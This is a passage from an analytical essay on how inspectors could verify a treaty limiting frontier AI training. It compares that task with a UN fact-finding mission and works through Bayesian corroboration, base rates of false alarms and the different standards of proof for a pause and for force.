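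| Sabotage, seizure or military strikes | "Credible evidence" | Any party, with a later review by the Executive Council |

The draft does not define "credible" or specify how certain the Executive Council must be before it finds a violation. The voting rules are a bigger problem. Because inspections need consensus, the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own site. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council vote to stop it.

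Yet any single party to the AI treaty could attack a data centre without asking the Executive Council first. The draft treats force as a last resort, to be used after sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council, except in emergencies. But a country that could not get an inspection approved might quickly run out of other options.

*Article IV* of a related draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives a larger role to an international agency. The agency would keep what it knew about declared training runs confidential unless it found a violation, in which case it would have to give every party enough information to judge the finding for itself. This is a good rule, since outsiders could never check the Mission's confidential interview records.

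Other proposals would not need a finding. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, describes a scheme in which the parties hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any of them can halt AI development by withholding its key. A party could do this on suspicion alone, or to slow down a competitor.

Some proposals would use risk as the trigger. Existential Risk Observatory's *new ai safety treaty paper out* describes the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which a pause would begin when AI safety institutes determined that the risks, including loss of control, had become unacceptable. The paper it announces, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), combines this trigger with a computing threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) discusses several possible triggers but bases its "Compute Pause Button" on the number of operations.

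An inspector can, in principle, count operations, but judging whether a risk is "unacceptable" requires a forecast and then a decision about how much danger people should have to bear. The Mission's method helps little with either, because it was designed to establish what had already happened and why. The forecaster Eli Lifland thinks disputes over such judgments are practically unavoidable. He still supports giving governments the power to block training, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks of their own work (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

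AI companies have mostly proposed to judge themselves. According to Kaplan, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki suggested that each company adopt "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements. A company would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely.

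Existing arrangements are voluntary. In September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as an invitation to companies to police themselves. In November Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model until at least January because of safety and security concerns (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*), but it chose the delay itself and could end it.

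Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their treaty did not exist. Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) repeated this when they published the proposal under the same title in July. The technical work is also unfinished. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) concluded in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that the methods the two countries might use to check each other vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

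### Finding witnesses and checking their accounts

The Mission's rule that a first-hand account needs independent support would suit investigations of AI training well, but witnesses would be scarce. The Mission interviewed more than 600 people about the 2017 attacks. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, and that the people critical to building the best models probably number in the hundreds. The head of one AI laboratory said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget.

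Suppose a hypothetical secret project has 100 insiders, each with a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one comes forward that year is 63 per cent, but the chance that two or more do is only 26 per cent. An inspector who insisted on two witnesses would therefore miss most such projects that year. She would do better to check one witness's account against purchase records, electricity use or the site itself, much as the Mission checked accounts against wounds and satellite images.

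Insiders would also be easy to identify. If only 100 people know about a project, almost any detail that makes a report convincing also narrows down who wrote it. The draft treaty offers whistleblowers asylum and protection from retaliation. Scher and colleagues hope that some would come forward because they feared the technology. This is plausible for researchers who think superintelligence could kill everyone, though such researchers may be less likely to join a secret project.

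Rivals also have a reason to accuse each other falsely, because a halt would slow a competitor. The draft's technical body would rely mainly on intelligence from the parties, so much of the evidence against China could come from the United States, and vice versa. In February 2003 the United States told the UN Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons, relying mainly on an Iraqi defector who later admitted he had made the story up. Even when two intelligence agencies agree, both may have relied on the same person. An AI inspector should therefore ask for the original images, documents and access to witnesses, rather than accept an agency's summary.

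### What images and patterns could still show

Satellite images can at best show that a site has enough power and cooling for a large training run. How useful this is depends on where the treaty sets its limit.

At 40 per cent utilisation, 100 H100 chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in about five months. They would draw roughly 130 kilowatts, about as much as 100 American homes, so a satellite would have little chance of identifying them. To address this, Scher and colleagues propose banning anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. Sixteen chips would take about two and a half years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations. Inspectors would then look for undeclared chips, which is easier than working out what a known set of chips has been doing.

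Images would still help find big undeclared sites, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many small clusters.

The Mission's argument from patterns is harder to apply to AI training. The Mission inferred that the attacks were organised because soldiers had done similar things in many villages, but a single secret training run provides no repetition to analyse. A run spread over 50 small sites might, if their owners had bought the same equipment through the same intermediaries and the sites exchanged data at the same times. Inspectors could also look for patterns in a country's declarations. Honest mistakes should sometimes overstate the number of chips at a site and sometimes understate it, so ten declarations that all leave out chips would be suspicious.

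### Ruling out innocent explanations

The Mission's hardest task was to show that the Tatmadaw wanted to destroy the Rohingya rather than only expel them. The draft AI treaty avoids most of this difficulty because it defines a violation mainly by what someone did. If someone develops AI without authorisation and beyond the treaty's limits, the parties must also assume that the aim is superintelligence.

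This would save inspectors from having to prove what a developer intended, but the presumption will sometimes be false. A company might underestimate the length of a training run and pass the limit by accident. The draft allows force against activities "aimed at" developing superintelligence, so under the presumption an accidental overrun could in theory be grounds for an attack. Any use of force would still have to be necessary and proportionate, but a better treaty would let the accused party rebut the presumption first.

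Inspectors would still have to exclude innocent explanations. A guarded building with a large power supply might house a bank's computers, a cryptocurrency mine or a military laboratory. Secrecy alone would not distinguish a banned training run from classified weapons research. The draft helps a little because the parties promise not to use deliberate concealment to impede verification. Breaking this promise would be a separate violation, which inspectors could establish without knowing what was inside the building.

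If the treaty worked, AI inspectors would also have an advantage over the Mission. When the Mission could not tell whether expulsion alone explained the evidence, it had no way to obtain the army's orders. An AI inspector could enter a facility, count the chips and examine records of how they had been used. She could often rule out an innocent explanation by checking it rather than arguing about its plausibility.

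The same approach would work less well for a trigger based on a model's capabilities. Inspectors would have to distinguish between what the model can do, what its developer knows and whether the developer meant to hide it. A treaty could avoid the question of intent by requiring a halt whenever a model has a certain ability, whether or not its developer knew. Inspectors would then need access to the model and a test that brings out its full ability.

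### How one cause can look like two signals

Suppose an inspector suspects a factory site. Before looking closely, she thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that it hides a banned training run, or odds of 1 to 19. She then learns three things:

- The site uses far more electricity than its declared business needs. She gives this a likelihood ratio of 4.
- The owner has installed an unusually large cooling system, with a ratio of 3.
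- A former contractor reports seeing AI chips being used for training inside, with a ratio of 5.

If these signals are independent, she can use Bayes' rule and multiply the odds by all three ratios:

1/19 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 60/19, or about 76 per cent

But a site that draws that much power will need a large cooling system, whatever its computers are doing. The electricity and the cooling have one cause, and she should count them once, with a ratio of 4:

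1/19 × 4 × 5 = 20/19, or about 51 per cent

The evidence seemed fairly strong but is now about as good as a coin toss. The Mission risked a similar mistake by citing the same sexual violence under three headings.

The source of the contractor's story also matters. If the story had reached the inspector only through a rival government that wanted the site closed, she might reduce its ratio from 5 to 2. The chance of a hidden run would then be about 30 per cent.

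Her starting estimate may be her weakest number, because nobody has a record of past secret training runs from which to calculate it. If she had begun at 1 per cent instead of 5, the electricity evidence and the contractor's original report would have raised her estimate only to about 17 per cent. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist, but might once governments recognised what was at stake. A treaty could itself make secret training more likely, because governments have more reason to hide training after they have promised not to do it.

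### Why most flagged sites could be innocent

The Mission knew that something terrible had happened, but an inspector who screens data centres for secret training does not know whether there is any to find. A warning sign therefore means something very different for the inspector.

Imagine that a country has 200 large sites, of which two hide banned training. A screening method flags 90 per cent of secret sites and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. On average, it will flag:

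- 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 secret sites
- 198 × 0.05 = 9.9 innocent sites

The share of flagged sites that are really secret is therefore:

1.8 / (1.8 + 9.9) ≈ 0.15

Although the method sounds accurate, only about 15 per cent of the flagged sites are concealing AI training, because innocent sites are far more common. If inspectors ordered a halt at all twelve flagged sites, they would be wrong at about ten.

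The problem gets worse in a larger search. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with over 10 megawatts of capacity. If only two of the 500 were secret, the same method would flag about 27 sites, and only 7 per cent of those would be secret. The draft treaty allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any country. That would cover the dozen flagged sites in the first example, but might not cover all 27 if most were in the same country.

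Corroborating each flag with a second method would help a great deal. If the second method were as accurate as the first and made independent mistakes, about 77 per cent of the sites flagged by both would be real violations. But if both methods measured heat, the second would repeat many of the first one's false alarms. Requiring two flags would also miss more violations, since a secret site would have only an 81 per cent chance of being flagged by both methods.

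### The cost of a mistaken halt and of a missed run

Whether a 15 per cent chance justifies a halt depends on which mistake is worse. If p is the probability that the banned run is real, and a halt would prevent the harm, halting is the better choice when:

p × cost of a missed run > (1 − p) × cost of a mistaken halt

If missing a run is nine times as bad as halting an innocent one, inspectors should act at any probability above 10 per cent. For a threshold of 15 per cent, missing a run would have to be about 5.7 times as bad. These ratios are hard to estimate, but the formula shows why no single standard of proof can suit every response, since a mistaken air strike would do far more harm than a mistaken brief pause.

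If the site also serves users, a mistaken halt could interrupt services they rely on. An inspection could expose trade secrets. Frequent false alarms might also lead countries to leave the treaty, which would end inspections there.

However, an innocent developer might lose little progress from a short halt to one run. When Anthropic delayed its pretraining, Lifland estimated that a six-week delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days if other research continued, though this was probably a slight underestimate. The estimate also suggests that a short pause would add little safety unless inspectors used the time to investigate.

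Missing a training run could be much worse. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could keep the option to restrain AI, argues that it would take far less effort to avoid training a dangerous model than to contain one afterwards, partly because a finished model is easy to copy. Scher and colleagues add that governments would then have to control how people ran AI models as well as how they trained them.

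But most runs just above the proposed limit would not cause a catastrophe. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, and anyone can download both models. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. That caution is sensible, but it means inspectors should not treat every overrun as though it had produced a superintelligence. Their response should take into account the size of the run and the methods used.

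### Acting on reasonable grounds

The best argument for acting on reasonable grounds is that conclusive proof could arrive too late. The draft treaty gives an accused party 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to answer it. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 35 hours, but would need nearly five months to reach 10²⁶. Inspectors would therefore have a realistic chance of interrupting the larger run, but not if they had to wait eight years, the time between the Mission's first findings and the Court's judgment.

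The accused party also usually has the best evidence of its own innocence. If it has done no illegal training, it can let inspectors into the site and show them its records. Asking for this access on weak evidence is much fairer than punishing someone on weak evidence, provided the inspectors protect trade secrets.

However, a finding made on reasonable grounds can still have a large chance of being wrong. The inspector in the first example had a 51 per cent chance of being right, and a prudent person could just about conclude that the run was real. If a rival published her finding, many people would probably treat it as a conviction. A government could exploit this by repeatedly making accusations that met the low standard, forcing its competitor to stop work each time.

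These arguments support two standards of proof. Reasonable grounds should be enough for an inspection, an order to preserve records and perhaps a short pause at the suspected site. Taking away chips, imposing sanctions or using force should require proof close to what the Court demands for genocide. The International Criminal Court's Appeals Chamber used the same logic when it accepted weaker evidence for arresting al-Bashir than for convicting him.

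To move from the 51 per cent stage to the 95 per cent stage, the inspector needs new evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 18. More satellite images are unlikely to be that strong, but records from inside the site easily could be. If she finds ordinary servers instead, her estimate should fall sharply and the pause should end.

A time limit would prevent a temporary measure from becoming a punishment. The draft treaty already sets one for emergency changes to its computing limits. The head of the technical body can make such a change immediately, but it expires after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The same rule could apply to a pause at a suspected site. If the owner refused to let inspectors in, the pause could continue until the owner admitted them, as a penalty for breaking the inspection rules.

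The two standards will not work if a party to the case also judges it. The Mission investigated Myanmar, but a separate court heard Myanmar's defence and decided whether it had broken the law. Under the draft AI treaty, the United States and China could be accuser, accused and judge in the same case. An independent technical body should be able to order an inspection without either country's consent, and should publish the standard it used and as much of its evidence as it safely can. The two powers might refuse to give up their veto, but keeping it would make the treaty weakest against the countries most able to break it.

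Military action is the hardest case, because it might have to happen quickly and nobody can reverse it. If a mistaken strike were as harmful as a missed training run, the formula would require a probability above 50 per cent, and the inspector's 51 per cent would just qualify. That is a good reason not to rely on the formula alone. It assumes that the strike would work and that the estimate is accurate, and 51 per cent could easily have been 30 or 17 with a different witness or starting point. If a mistaken strike could start a war between nuclear powers, it might be nine times as harmful as the missed run, and the required probability would rise to 90 per cent.
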